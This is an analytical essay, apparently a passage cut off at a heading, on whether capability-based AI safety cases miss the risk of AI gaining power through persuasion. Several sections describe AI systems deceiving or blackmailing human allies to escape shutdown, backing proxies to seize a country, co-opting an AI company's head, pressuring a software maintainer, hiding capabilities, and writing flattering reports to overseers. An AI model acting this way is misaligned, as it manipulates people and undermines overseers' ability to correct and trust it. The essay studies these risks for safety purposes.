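# Judging advanced AI as a human-like agent: social manipulation and the limits of capability-based safety arguments

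## Tools, agents and arguments from missing capabilities

AI developers often justify releasing a new system by pointing to things it cannot do. For instance, they test whether it could give real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. If it could not, they treat that as a reason to think the system is safe. Some writers on AI risk believe this reasoning has a gap. People have won over their supervisors, built coalitions and founded mass movements with little more than talk and planning, and a sufficiently able AI system might do the same even if it showed no dangerous technical skill in tests. Whether this "argument from human precedent" succeeds depends partly on evidence about influence through words and partly on an older disagreement about what kind of thing an advanced AI system is.

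The argument concerns general AI systems, which can do most kinds of intellectual work, including making and carrying out plans in the real world. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) describes the full-strength version of such a system as combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A chess program is intelligent in this sense but narrow, and a chatbot may cover a wide range of subjects but still need a person to direct it at each step.

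On the tool view, an AI system is an instrument whose effects depend on the people who use and supervise it. After an accident, someone who holds this view will ask who was using the system and who should have been supervising it. On the agent view, an AI system can pursue goals of its own accord, so a safety assessment has to cover the system's choices as well as its users'. Having a goal here means only that the system keeps picking actions that bring some outcome closer, and tries something else when the first attempt fails. It does not require the system to be conscious.

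### Ability, tendency and setting

Disputes about whether such a system is dangerous usually involve three separate questions: what it can do, what it tends to do, and what its setting lets it do. A locksmith can open most of the front doors in a street, but few locksmiths want to burgle, and those who do still face neighbours, alarms and the police. Similarly, an AI system might be able to write a convincing letter in the name of someone's bank, but usually refuse to, and have no email account to send it from. Any of these facts can change while the others stay the same. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) therefore sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power for the most advanced AI, and treats its boundary as changing with tools, permissions and operating environments.

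Specialists also mix up these questions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers sample wordings for what it calls capability-oriented arguments. One is that a system cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it, which is a claim about ability. Another is that safety training makes the system refuse forbidden requests in the scenarios tested, which is a claim about tendency. A system that refuses may still be able to comply, and a cleverer request or some retraining may bring the ability out. A third sample concedes that the system could do serious harm but maintains that restrictions prevent it and that nobody will steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which is a claim about setting.

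### How a capability-based safety argument works

A capability-based safety argument holds that a system is safe because tests show it cannot do certain dangerous things. For example, a developer worried that a chatbot might help an amateur produce a pathogen could give it a range of relevant tasks and ask biologists to judge the answers. If the answers contain nothing useful to an amateur, the developer concludes that it can release the chatbot.

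Failing a capability test shows that a system can't cause a particular harm only if the test would have brought out the ability and the harm requires that ability. If both are true, the developer can say that the system will not help an amateur make a pathogen. To conclude that the system is safe, the developer must also assume that its list of dangerous abilities covers every serious route to harm. The argument from human precedent is an objection to this last assumption.

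Arguments of this kind now often appear inside a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The format comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketch one for an imaginary model open to anyone with a free online account. The objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event killing a thousand or more people below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the system could not cause such harm even if it tried, because its capabilities stay below a series of "red lines". The evidence includes test results, consultations with experts on where the red lines belong, and reports by outside testers. The scope covers a year of expected improvement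 in the software and prompting around the model, and a limited amount of extra training, after which the developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness.

They put the burden of proof on the developer, whose system counts as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. They also say that a developer can't just report that its system falls below every capability threshold (a level of ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards). It has to explain why a system below those thresholds is safe enough. A reviewer applying that standard could reasonably ask why no red line covers winning people over. If there is a gap, it is in the developers' lists, and the safety case format leaves room to fix it.

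Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out a sequence of four kinds of argument to which developers can turn as AI grows more powerful:

| Kind of argument | Claim | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | What it can do |
| Control | The system could not cause one given the control measures in place | What its setting lets it do |
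| Trustworthiness | The system behaves well although it could do great harm | What it tends to do |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers vouch for the system | Any of these, at second hand |

The claim that a system is unable to cause harm is the simplest safety argument and the first to stop holding as systems improve. It is also hard to establish for "any realistic setting", since realistic settings include people the system can talk to. Buhl and colleagues likewise expect developers of much more capable systems to argue from safeguards or from the system's behaviour. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins (2026) reports that safety cases have become part of developers' own policies and international research agendas, and calls for firmer foundations taken from older safety-critical industries. Feakins's worked example covers both the capability to help with chemical, biological, radiological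 or nuclear weapons and deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Considering the two together is sensible because a deceptive system might also hide what it can do.

### Persuasion and manipulation

If the missing capability is influence over people, it needs a definition, and a good one is hard to find. Persuasion, in the broad sense, means changing what someone believes or does through communication, fairly or not. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or getting around their judgement. Philosophers often reserve "rational persuasion" for giving honest reasons and place manipulation somewhere between that and coercion.

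Manipulation is hard to define even in ordinary cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives the example of Irving, who has failed to convince Tonya with reasons. He might then exaggerate the benefits, make her feel guilty, nag, threaten to sulk, or lead her to doubt her own judgement. Most people would call any of these tactics manipulative, but they have little obvious in common. Some theorists say that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken strictly, that would cover subliminal advertising, if it worked as people imagine, but none of Irving's tactics. Others say that manipulation is hidden influence, which covers deception but not nagging or guilt trips, because the victim can hardly miss those. Still others define it as trickery, or as pressure short of force. The definition given above draws on the ideas of trickery and bypassed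 judgement, and leaves open whether visible pressure counts.

All these accounts have trouble with framing. A surgeon can truthfully tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die from it, and some evidence suggests that more patients agree after hearing the first version. The surgeon has to choose one wording, or at least mention one first. Philosophers have not agreed on when such a choice becomes manipulative. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, calls telling manipulation apart from persuasion and other forms of power "both important and difficult", and Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, finds that the field still lacks a broad theory of what manipulation is and when it is wrong.

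The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025, and applying the ban requires a case-by-case assessment, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guidance page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban on manipulative techniques applies even where nobody intended to manipulate. Regulators therefore don't have to decide whether software can have intentions. The law firm Wiggin highlights factors from the Commission's guidelines for separating unlawful manipulation from lawful persuasion, including how transparent the system is, whether its design undermines autonomy, and whether the user consented. These are matters of degree, and the guidelines are non-binding.

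Whether an AI system influences people by fair means is only part of the safety problem. An overseer is someone whose job is to check, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. A gatekeeper is anyone whose consent an agent needs to reach its aim, such as an official or a software maintainer. Either might be persuaded by a lie or by a series of carefully selected true statements. A test for deception alone would miss the second case, and a test that measures only how far people change their minds cannot distinguish a good argument from a trick.

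### The dispute over "tool AI"

In a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI, Holden Karnofsky (2012) argued that an advanced AI system need not have any reason to trick the people it works for. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as a model. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore, and it has nothing to gain from misleading anyone.

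Karnofsky described tools and agents as two sets of instructions with the same first step: calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed body of data D. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely consequences of A and the alternatives to it, while an agent carries out A. Programmers can leave out the execution wherever they can separate it from the calculation, which Karnofsky thought possible for nearly all existing software. He expected general AI to work as a tool by default. He argued that people who built agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and that the remedy was security against reckless developers.

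By September 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both of the institute, had posted replies, as Karnofsky noted in an update. The problem most relevant to manipulation is in the tool's second step. A plan for curing a disease may be far too complicated for anyone to check, so the program needs some standard for deciding what to include in its summary. If that standard depends on how the reader reacts, the program is choosing words for their effect on a person, even though nobody wrote an "execute" step. The post *Tools versus agents* gives the example of a request to "prevent human suffering", for which the program finds two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. A person who sees honest descriptions of both plans can easily choose between them. Safety therefore depends on the description, which might omit the drawback that matters most to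 people or make it sound as mild as possible.

The essayist Gwern raised a different objection in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that people will tend to replace tools with agents even if tools are safer. One reason is that human checks limit speed. If a human check takes up a fraction *h* of the time a process needs, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times faster. A trading firm whose human supervisors account for half the delay can at most double its speed. Human checks also become less useful over time. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, the human partner was at first an asset, but by about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, increasingly decided games. Supervisors who can no longer improve on the machine's choices lose their skills and end up approving whatever it chooses.

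Gwern also argues that agency makes a system more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own experiments or training examples learns more than one that has to take whatever data it gets. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, began by imitating human games and became superhuman only after it played against itself. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, since it can decline to act and only give advice. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when to hold back, and it covers only performance, not the harm a disaster would do. Gwern allows that regulation and fear of rare catastrophes may slow the shift from tools to agents.

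Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, came closest to rehabilitating the tool view. Drexler pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services, each developed for a task, with agents as one class of product among others. People would hand over fast tactical decisions, such as aiming a missile or executing a trade, but would have the time and motive to keep strategic decisions for themselves. A system good enough to make excellent decisions could just as well suggest excellent options.

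Drexler also had an answer to the problem of the slanted summary. Let *p* be the chance that a client follows a piece of advice and *V* the value of the outcome if the client does, and suppose that advice nobody follows is worth nothing. An adviser optimised to produce results is in effect maximising *p* × *V*, so it can raise its score by raising *p*, for example by playing down the risks. An adviser optimised for *V* alone gains nothing from making the client more likely to accept. This seems correct, but developers may not choose this design. Drexler expected competition to favour systems that strongly manipulate human choices, because the most popular advice is often not the best.

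Gwern has mostly been right about the commercial question. Developers now sell agents that work for hours with little supervision, writing and running software, reading the results and deciding what to try next. These agents don't fit well with the idea of supervised use, in which people set the task, see the output and decide what to do with it. Someone who leaves an agent running overnight has set the task, but by morning the agent has already acted on most of its own output.

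This doesn't show that the agent view is entirely right. An "agent" in the product sense carries out an assignment from a person, whereas on the agent view a system can have goals beyond its assignment. The same model can also answer questions in a chat window or run as an agent, with only the surrounding software and its permissions changed. Whether it is a tool or an agent therefore depends partly on the setting. The model's tendencies also matter, and developers may not have intended them. Gwern had thought the idea that agent-like behaviour could emerge inside a tool was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, proved good at imitating agents. Some writers, including Aguirre, still want developers to build only tools.

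### What AI experts believe

The two views also appear among people who work on AI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. About two thirds were academic researchers, and roughly one in eleven specialized in AI safety. The experts rated their familiarity with various technical terms and their agreement with nine statements, which Field had distilled from transcripts of 42 earlier interviews.

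Field looked for statements on which people's answers were correlated, and found two clusters. In the "controllable tool" cluster, respondents who thought that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, respondents who thought that advanced AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation and control also tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The clusters describe correlations between answers rather than separate groups of respondents, and many people gave mixed answers. Of the respondents, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals, and 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge.

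The survey's best-known figure is that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the body of the paper gives 77%). The detailed results also show that 21% knew the idea of "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, while some 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. This is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation. The abstract wrongly gives the 21% as the share who had heard of it.

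Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. The data support this only weakly. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it.

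The sample limits the results further. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. In a random sample of 111, the 78% figure would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. This sample was not random, and as Field acknowledges, people interested in AI safety were probably more likely to answer. The survey is decent evidence that the two clusters of belief exist among AI researchers, but poor evidence of how common either one is. Field also had respondents read one of four short passages (three warnings about AI or technology in general and one ordinary news story) and then rate the statements again. Opinions barely changed, but only 87 people remained by that stage, about 22 per passage,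 so the survey could have detected only a large shift.

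## The argument from what people can already do

Someone can accept the argument from human precedent without holding the "uncontrollable agent" beliefs in Field's survey. It involves no prediction that AI systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves, or that a catastrophe is likely. Its target is a kind of safety argument. Written out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Precedent: some people have gained great influence by communication and planning alone.
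2. Ability: a general AI system would match the abilities those people used.
3. Access: it would have comparable channels to other people.
4. Motive: it might have reason to use them.
5. Conclusion: a safety argument that leaves out this route to harm is incomplete.

The precedent premise shows that the route exists. Without it, a developer could reply that nobody has ever done serious harm with words alone, and that no safety argument can cover every harm somebody imagines. "Words alone" here means that the leader personally contributed talk and planning, and that other people supplied the force and the funds because the leader had won them over. Revolutionaries get armies this way, and company founders get investors' money.

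If the ability premise is false, history shows that some people are dangerous, but not that the system is. If the access premise is false, the system may be as persuasive as any demagogue but have almost nobody to manipulate. For example, it might run on an isolated computer whose output one engineer reads once a week. The developer could still argue that the system is safe, but the argument would depend on the setting and the engineer rather than on the system lacking an ability.

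A critic does not always need the motive premise. A developer who argues from inability, as in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. A critic can show a gap in that claim with precedent, ability and access alone. Motive matters when the developer argues from the system's good behaviour, or when the critic claims that the system is actually dangerous. Even then, the motive can belong to someone else, such as a politician who uses the system to prepare a coup.

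A developer can accept this modest conclusion and fill the gap, either by testing how well the system can influence people or by limiting whom it can talk to. The developer might also reply that influencing people is too slow or too unlikely a way to cause harm on the scale at issue. That may be right for many systems, but it is a claim about how people respond to persuasion, and tests of skill in biology or hacking provide no evidence for it.

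### How able, and how many copies?

The ability premise is harder to satisfy than it sounds. Many people who are good at most kinds of intellectual work could never found a religion or win over a parliament. The premise therefore requires a system that matches the rare people who could, or something else that makes up for the difference.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2024) also sets the bar that high. In a short FAQ in *Artificial General Intelligence*, he asks the reader to imagine giving an AI seed capital and telling it to found a company. The AI does this as skilfully as the most competent and experienced "remote-only human CEO", and its owner can run millions of copies at $0.10 an hour each. Byrnes uses the example to answer people who doubt that anyone would want such a system, but it also illustrates the ability and access premises. A remote chief executive has to win over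 investors, recruit managers and negotiate with suppliers by email and video call. If a person can do that job remotely, the lack of a body would not stop an AI system from doing it.

Byrnes was describing a future kind of AI and said that ChatGPT was not an example. One reader objected to drawing such a sharp line. The reader argued that as language models gain longer memories, more senses and better reasoning, they will come to look like a new intelligent species, with no clear moment at which the tool becomes an agent. Byrnes answered that the FAQ was for people who don't already picture this. He said a random ChatGPT user asked to imagine a better ChatGPT will describe today's world with fewer errors and better essays. Byrnes and the reader barely disagree about AI, but if the reader is right about the smooth path, developers will get no obvious signal that it is time to start testing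 for influence.

*Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), an essay published by the research group Forethought, gives a rough scale of persuasive ability. Its tiers are the median person, the median professional at their own job (a salesperson selling, a diplomat negotiating), and the human peak, for which Linch's examples include Zhou Enlai in diplomacy and Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation. A superhuman persuader would be meaningfully better than the peak on several important dimensions. Linch compares this to being substantially better at politics than Clinton, not to hypnosis or strings of words that hijack the brain.

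Linch places the AI systems of mid-2026 between the professional and peak tiers in laboratory conversations, but only between the median person and the median professional outside the laboratory. If that estimate is right, the ability premise is not yet true for founding movements or running long campaigns. The estimate is a judgement, and a conservative one by the field's standards. Linch admits in a companion piece, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), that people understand AI's persuasive ability much less well than its ability in mathematics or cybersecurity.

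The December essay goes well beyond the argument from human precedent. Linch expects AI to become more persuasive than any human fairly soon, calls this a key ability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to an AI takeover, and wants people to do far more about it. Even without a takeover, such persuasion could spread false beliefs at a time when good judgement is unusually important, or lock in preferences that people would have dropped on reflection.

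Linch partly retracts this in a note. Linch wrote most of the essay before METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research. This weakens the claim about the earliest routes to takeover, since a system that can automate AI research would have technical options and might not need to persuade anyone. It does little to weaken the argument from human precedent, which only requires AI to match the most persuasive humans.

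AI systems might not need exceptional intelligence to be dangerous if there were enough of them. Holden Karnofsky, who had defended tool AI in 2012, makes this case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He supposes that AI systems with roughly human abilities coordinate against humanity, and asks whether they could win. Training the first such system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained it could use the same machines to run a great many copies. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ per second to run. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (roughly 300 million years), or 300 million copies for a year.

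That is more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, reserves included, and between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky adapted the two inputs from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra and chose them to fit human-level AI arriving around 2036. An error in either input would change the result in proportion, so if each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would be 30 million copies. Karnofsky says that the report's central estimates, taken together, would give a higher figure. He also leaves out any further hardware the copies might rent with money they earn.

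Critics doubt that anyone could put so many copies to work so quickly. A manager who received a thousand new staff overnight would have to write job descriptions, set up a chain of command and stop people from undoing each other's work, and managing a million would be harder still. Rival governments would also be racing for the same technology, so the first owner might not be the only one for long. These are fair doubts about the figure of 300 million, but they weaken Karnofsky's conclusion less, because it would hold with a much smaller number.

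When the aim is influence, the advantage of having many copies has a different limit. With 300 million copies, there would be one for about every 27 people on Earth, which allows a great deal of personal attention. But a minister can take only so many calls in a day. Extra copies help most when there are many possible targets and any of them will do, as when someone wants followers or one careless employee among thousands, and least when a particular gatekeeper has to agree. Copies of one model are also likely to share habits, so people who have seen through one may recognise the others.

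The AI systems in Karnofsky's scenario break into computers, trade on financial markets and develop weapons, and he says explicitly that by "defeat" he does not mean subtle manipulation. They also use persuasion to get somewhere safe from being switched off, recruiting human allies to rent servers and buy property for them. They win these allies by deception or blackmail, or by honest promises of better treatment once the AI systems are in charge. A developer's list of dangerous abilities would probably include the hacking and the weapons but might well omit the recruiting, which is one of Karnofsky's main answers to the suggestion that people could just unplug the machines.

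### Luck, resistance and evolution

Even a system with the right abilities might fail, because societies resist people who try to take them over. The post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes a disagreement between its author and a friend on this point. The friend held that there is "mostly an efficient market for power". A security hole in software stays open until someone patches it, the friend argued, but people notice strange events, adapt and push back. The author answered by pointing to powerful figures in history: "if he could do it so can an ASI!" (an artificial superintelligence). In the author's scenario, the system would choose a human proxy, or preferably several, and help them take over a country.

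One objection is that such figures were lucky, since Lenin needed a war and a great many would-be Lenins died in obscurity. The post replies that Lenin failed for years before his chance came, and that an AI system could also wait, or back many proxies at once and drop those who made no progress. The author adds that several dictators had an unusually explicit desire for power, and some published their plans years in advance. Since few people have such a desire, the author takes its frequency among dictators as evidence that they succeeded by trying.

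Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of all dictators had such ambitions, but only one person in 10,000 does. By Bayes' rule, having the ambition multiplies someone's chance of becoming a dictator by 0.5 ÷ 0.0001, or 5,000. If a random person's chance is one in 100 million, the ambitious person's is one in 20,000, so almost everyone who tries still fails. An AI system that backed 20,000 such people could expect one success, but only if it could easily find and support them and their attempts were independent. In practice, proxies in the same country would compete for the same office, and exposing one would alert the authorities to the others.

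The post also describes an easier plan, in which the system wins over the head of an AI company. The company's models write code that runs almost everywhere and talk to hundreds of millions of people, so this one person's support would be more useful to the system than a mass movement. The friend's point about resistance is weaker here, because the public would not notice anything until later. But a company has a board, staff and regulators, and its head may not be able to hand over much without their noticing.

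Another objection is that evolution has already honed persuasion in people. A commenter on the post points out that the ability to persuade others, unlike mathematical ability, has affected reproductive success for a very long time. Human persuasion may therefore have little room for improvement, so AI systems should become superhuman at mathematics and programming long before they become superhuman at persuasion. One could add that people have had just as long to get better at resisting it. The commenter was not fully convinced, because they had seen language models write good oral arguments for the US Supreme Court.

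If the objection is correct, it limits how far AI systems can exceed people. It gives no reason to think they cannot equal people, which is all the argument from human precedent requires. The objection is therefore a much bigger problem for Linch's forecast. Even against the forecast it is incomplete, because evolution worked on people who had one body, a few hundred acquaintances and limited time. Another commenter suggests that a system with a good enough model of a particular person could try many arguments on the model and use whichever worked best. No human persuader can rehearse on that scale, though such a model may not be possible. A third commenter doubts that persuasion depends mainly on finding the right argument, and cites Charles Manson, who controlled his followers with drugs and power games.

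Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, makes an argument that does not depend on human psychology. Binder argues that most persuasion works by truthfully showing people that something is in their interest, and compares the persuader to a financial market maker, who buys from people who want to sell now, sells later to people who want to buy, and keeps the difference, so that everyone gains. Suppose an action is worth *b* to the listener and *a* to the persuader. Honest evidence is enough to persuade the listener whenever *b* is positive, so the persuader can look for the action with the highest *a* among those with positive *b*. A system that knows more about the world and the listener will find more such actions. Binder therefore treats honest persuasion as a lower bound on how persuasive an AI system could be, and expects that bound to become superhuman.

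This is a good answer to the claim that human evolution has left no room for improvement, because evolution could not have stored knowledge of mutually profitable deals in anyone's genes. But a deal can be good for the two parties and bad for others. An overworked software maintainer gains by handing some duties to a capable volunteer, and the volunteer gains the right to publish code that thousands of companies will install. If the volunteer is an AI system with a hidden purpose, it could have made this deal without telling the maintainer anything false about the workload.

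*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* compares a persuasive AI to an adviser who is right so often that it would be foolish not to rely on them. People tend to picture a salesman's pitch instead, which they can refuse to listen to. The danger with the adviser is that the listener won't notice when one piece of advice is off, or won't bother to look into it. The resistance the friend had in mind depends on people noticing something strange, and the adviser's bad advice may not look strange at all.

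### A bound on ability or a model of the mind

People may compare AI systems with humans to show what is possible or to predict what a system will want and how it will react. For the first purpose, if a person could build a following by letter and telephone, then letters and telephones are enough to build one. Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, but their other behaviour, such as building nests, was no guide to what aeroplanes would do. In the same way, the comparison with people can give a lower bound on a system's ability even if it is worthless as a guide to its motives.

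The bound does not automatically apply to AI, because some of what makes people persuasive may depend on their being people. Critics of takeover scenarios point out that great leaders relied on physical presence and on a reputation for courage or success that followers could see for themselves. An AI system that communicates by text or video might not inspire the same loyalty. If it worked through a human front man, it would depend on someone who could change sides. Defenders of the scenarios reply that many people in history have ruled through a monarch, although some lost their power when the monarch stopped listening to them.

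It is also unclear how a system would learn these skills. People acquire them over years of dealing with one another, and many clever people never do. Language models have trained on a large share of what people have written and then talked with millions of users, which might be enough to learn conversation. It seems less likely to teach a system how to hold a coalition together for ten years, since few people write down the details of how they did it and feedback on any new attempt would take just as long. Byrnes's remote-only chief executive is a fair way to describe what remains of the bound. It covers what people have done at a distance, but not what they could do only in person.

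Venkatesh Rao, a technology writer, rejects even this much. In the essay *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, Rao accuses people who fear AI of imagining machines with "super" versions of poorly understood human traits, such as intentionality and general intelligence. Rao holds that these words have a clear meaning only for a being with a point of view, one that there is "something it is like to be." The phrase comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who asked what it is like for a bat to be a bat. A measurable improvement, such as looking more moves ahead, does not add up to superintelligence, just as a printed bus timetable is not smarter than a passenger who can't memorise it.

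Rao leaves open the possibility that a machine could have a point of view. He imagines surgeons replacing a salamander's neurons one at a time with silicon circuits, and sees no decisive reason why the creature's experience must disappear. But he denies that a model trained on text and images from the internet could have any experience. A child has a body and a location, and learns to tell itself apart from a stable world, whereas Rao considers internet data a junk heap that is not about the world in any coherent way. A machine raised in a robot body might do better, but he thinks it is about as likely to become a special danger as ghosts are to be real.

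In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, Byrnes replied that there is still reason to worry about AI even if Rao is right that only robots can become powerful agents, because people will sooner or later train robots. Byrnes argued that Rao would still have to show that nobody will ever do this, that such robots could not overpower humanity, or that they would not want to. Byrnes disagreed with all three claims and found no argument in the essay for the third.

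There is a simpler reply when the danger is influence. A fraudulent letter affects its reader in the same way whether or not its author is conscious. The ability premise is about effects on other people, which anyone can observe without settling what machines experience. Rao's remark about games is more troublesome. He notes that Go is a closed world in which the board contains everything there is to know, so superhuman skill at Go is no reason to expect superhuman skill at politics. A defender of the argument from human precedent can accept this sound warning against extrapolating from games, since the evidence for the ability premise has to come from how well AI systems deal with people.

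### Motives without human nature

The case against using people as a guide to motives is much stronger. Eric Drexler, whose picture of AI as a set of services came up in the dispute over tools, makes this case in *The Resource Frame* (2026). He contrasts a "creature frame", in which people expect any intelligent system to pursue its own goals and resist its limits, with a "resource frame", in which intelligence is a supply of abilities that people can organise as they like. The creature frame feels natural because every intelligence people have met so far is a product of biological evolution.

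Drexler argues that drives for self-preservation and power do not arise by default in AI, because machine learning and evolution select for different things. Evolution acts on whole organisms, and those that died before reproducing left no descendants, so every mental ability in animals developed in the service of survival. In machine learning, developers adjust a model's internal numbers to improve its score on tasks like predicting text or following instructions, and that score does not depend on the model's continued existence. One system may also consist of dozens of models that start up for a single job and then stop, with no lasting individual whose survival could be at stake.

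The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes a similar point in *What Does AI Want?*, where he blames an accident of language. The word "goal" covers both the permanent, non-negotiable drives of evolved creatures and the narrow, temporary targets of a program. Boudry says that an AI system nobody is using will just sit there forever. This is true of a chatbot, but it is less reassuring about an agent that someone has set to work overnight, because that agent has a target all night and may have thousands of chances to pursue it through other people.

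Drexler also concedes that language models learn from text by and about people who want to stay alive, gain power and carry out long-term plans, and that a model can reproduce these patterns when the context prompts them. He calls this the mimicry channel, and he expects behaviour learned this way to depend on context and to be easier to change than an evolved drive. He may be right, but a system that imitates an ambitious schemer well enough can still deceive its overseer, who has little reason to care whether the behaviour came from imitation or from a drive.

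Drexler then argues that the burden of proof favours the resource frame, because people who hold the creature frame must show that dangerous agency emerges in every sufficiently capable AI, whereas he needs only some designs that avoid it. This is a fair answer to anyone who says that disaster is inevitable, but it doesn't help a developer defend a particular product. A safety case is about one system in one setting, and the existence of a safer design elsewhere doesn't show that this system is safe. The motive premise requires only that the system *might* have reason to influence people, and Drexler's concession about mimicry is enough to support that.

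Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher, draws on many of the same facts but views the human comparison more favourably. Herd (2025), in *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, notes that people are competent, goal-directed, unpredictable and sometimes deceptive, and that instrumental convergence applies to them too. These are the properties that worry people about advanced AI, and someone who pictures an AI agent as a person rather than a calculator will at least expect it to have them. Herd also thinks the comparison is becoming more accurate, because agents built on language models resemble humans more than they resemble the perfect maximisers of older theory, and lasting memory would increase the resemblance.

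But Herd calls this position "guardedly" anthropomorphic and insists on one difference between humans and AI systems. Humans seem to have elaborate inborn mechanisms that make them care about others and about what others think of them. Herd estimates that these mechanisms are weak or absent in 5 to 10% of people, and believes that no AI system yet built or proposed has them. Training a system to behave well or to understand ethics would not necessarily give it these mechanisms. So it would be a serious mistake to assume that an AI system is harmless because people who act like it usually are.

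Most people who could manipulate a colleague don't, partly because they would feel guilty or fear the shame of being caught. An AI system without human instincts might have neither restraint. But people also seek power out of vanity, envy, resentment and fear of death, and there is no particular reason to expect those motives in a machine either. The human comparison is therefore a poor basis for confidence that AI systems will behave decently or that they will crave power. Human behavior still shows what is possible through communication.

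Herd suspects that human-like agents will alarm the public while they are still too weak to do great harm, and so leans weakly towards developing them sooner. One commenter on Herd's essay expects the opposite, since some people have already fallen in love with chatbots and "love is blind". Herd allows for both reactions. The commenter's point is more relevant to persuasion, because a system that people treat as a friend has better access to them, whether or not they are right about its character.

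If human nature is a poor guide, the motive premise needs other support. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists the usual reasons for expecting goal-directed AI before criticising the overall case. Systems that pursue goals are economically valuable, and training may produce them even if nobody intends it. "Coherence arguments" add, roughly, that an agent whose choices fit no consistent goal will waste resources, so pressure to perform well pushes systems towards having one. The economic reason has held up best since then, as there is now a market for AI agents.

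An assigned task can give an AI agent reason enough to influence someone, even if the agent has no wish to survive and no ambition beyond the task. Suppose a company tells an agent to get a change accepted into a piece of software, and the maintainer refuses. The agent could improve the change, give up, or put pressure on the maintainer. If pressure works, an agent that cares only about the result has a reason to apply it. Agents have resorted to social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information), as Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) mention in a review of the year's incidents in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*.

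This kind of motive is much easier to establish than a desire for power, but it supports a weaker claim. An agent that pressures a maintainer in order to finish a task has no obvious reason to go on to found a movement. A critic who thinks it would do so has to argue that the task is very large, that the system acquired a longer-lasting aim in training, or that a person with such an aim is directing it. The historical leaders who make the precedent premise striking all had large aims of their own. An AI system with their abilities but only small, short-lived aims would do a different and more scattered kind of harm.

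Persuasion may not even require a target. Linch also counts cases where nobody, including the system, sets out to persuade, but training has selected a disposition that has the same effect. For example, if users reward agreement, a system trained on their ratings will flatter them by agreeing too much. Drexler considers this kind of selection more worrying than any struggle for survival, and compares it to the breeding of domestic animals. Dogs keep their puppyish looks into adulthood, and people find those looks hard to resist, even though the dogs didn't plan this. Similarly, if overseers tend to approve systems that reassure them, an AI system that reports to an overseer could come to write reassuring reports.

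## The historical record of influence without force

Precedent looks like the easiest of the four premises to establish, since anyone can name a demagogue or a prophet. The post *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* makes a strong version of the claim, that a brilliant manipulator can quickly gain power over millions of people even while others actively try to prevent it. Some people have certainly gained such power, but it is less clear that they did so quickly or because they were brilliant.

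### Three conquests

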